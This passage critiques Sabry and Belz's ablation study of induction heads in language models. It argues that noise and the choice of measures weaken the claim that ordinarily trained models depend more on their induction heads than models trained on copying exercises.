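Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads in every condition, and it hurt ordinary models most. Sabry and Belz conclude that ordinary training produces a few induction heads that the model depends on, while the exercises produce more induction heads with overlapping functions.

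The evidence that ordinary models depend more on their induction heads is weaker than it looks from the induction-head columns alone. Removing random heads improved the smallest ordinary model by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. Subtracting the effect of random removal also reverses the order at 0.5 billion parameters, where the induction heads then account for about 10 points of damage in the ordinary model and about 14 in the model trained on forward copying. The ordinary model still depends more on its induction heads at the other two sizes, with about 40 points of damage against 12 and about 16 against 12.

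The safer finding is that a head's induction score is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it. This matters for any study that selects heads by that score, including studies that measure loss. But when Sabry and Belz removed heads, they measured only few-shot accuracy, and some of their tasks, such as choosing an item from a list, require copying from the prompt. They measured loss only as an average over whole texts, so we can't tell from their experiment whether extra practice at copying raises the in-context learning score, or how much removing the heads would lower it.
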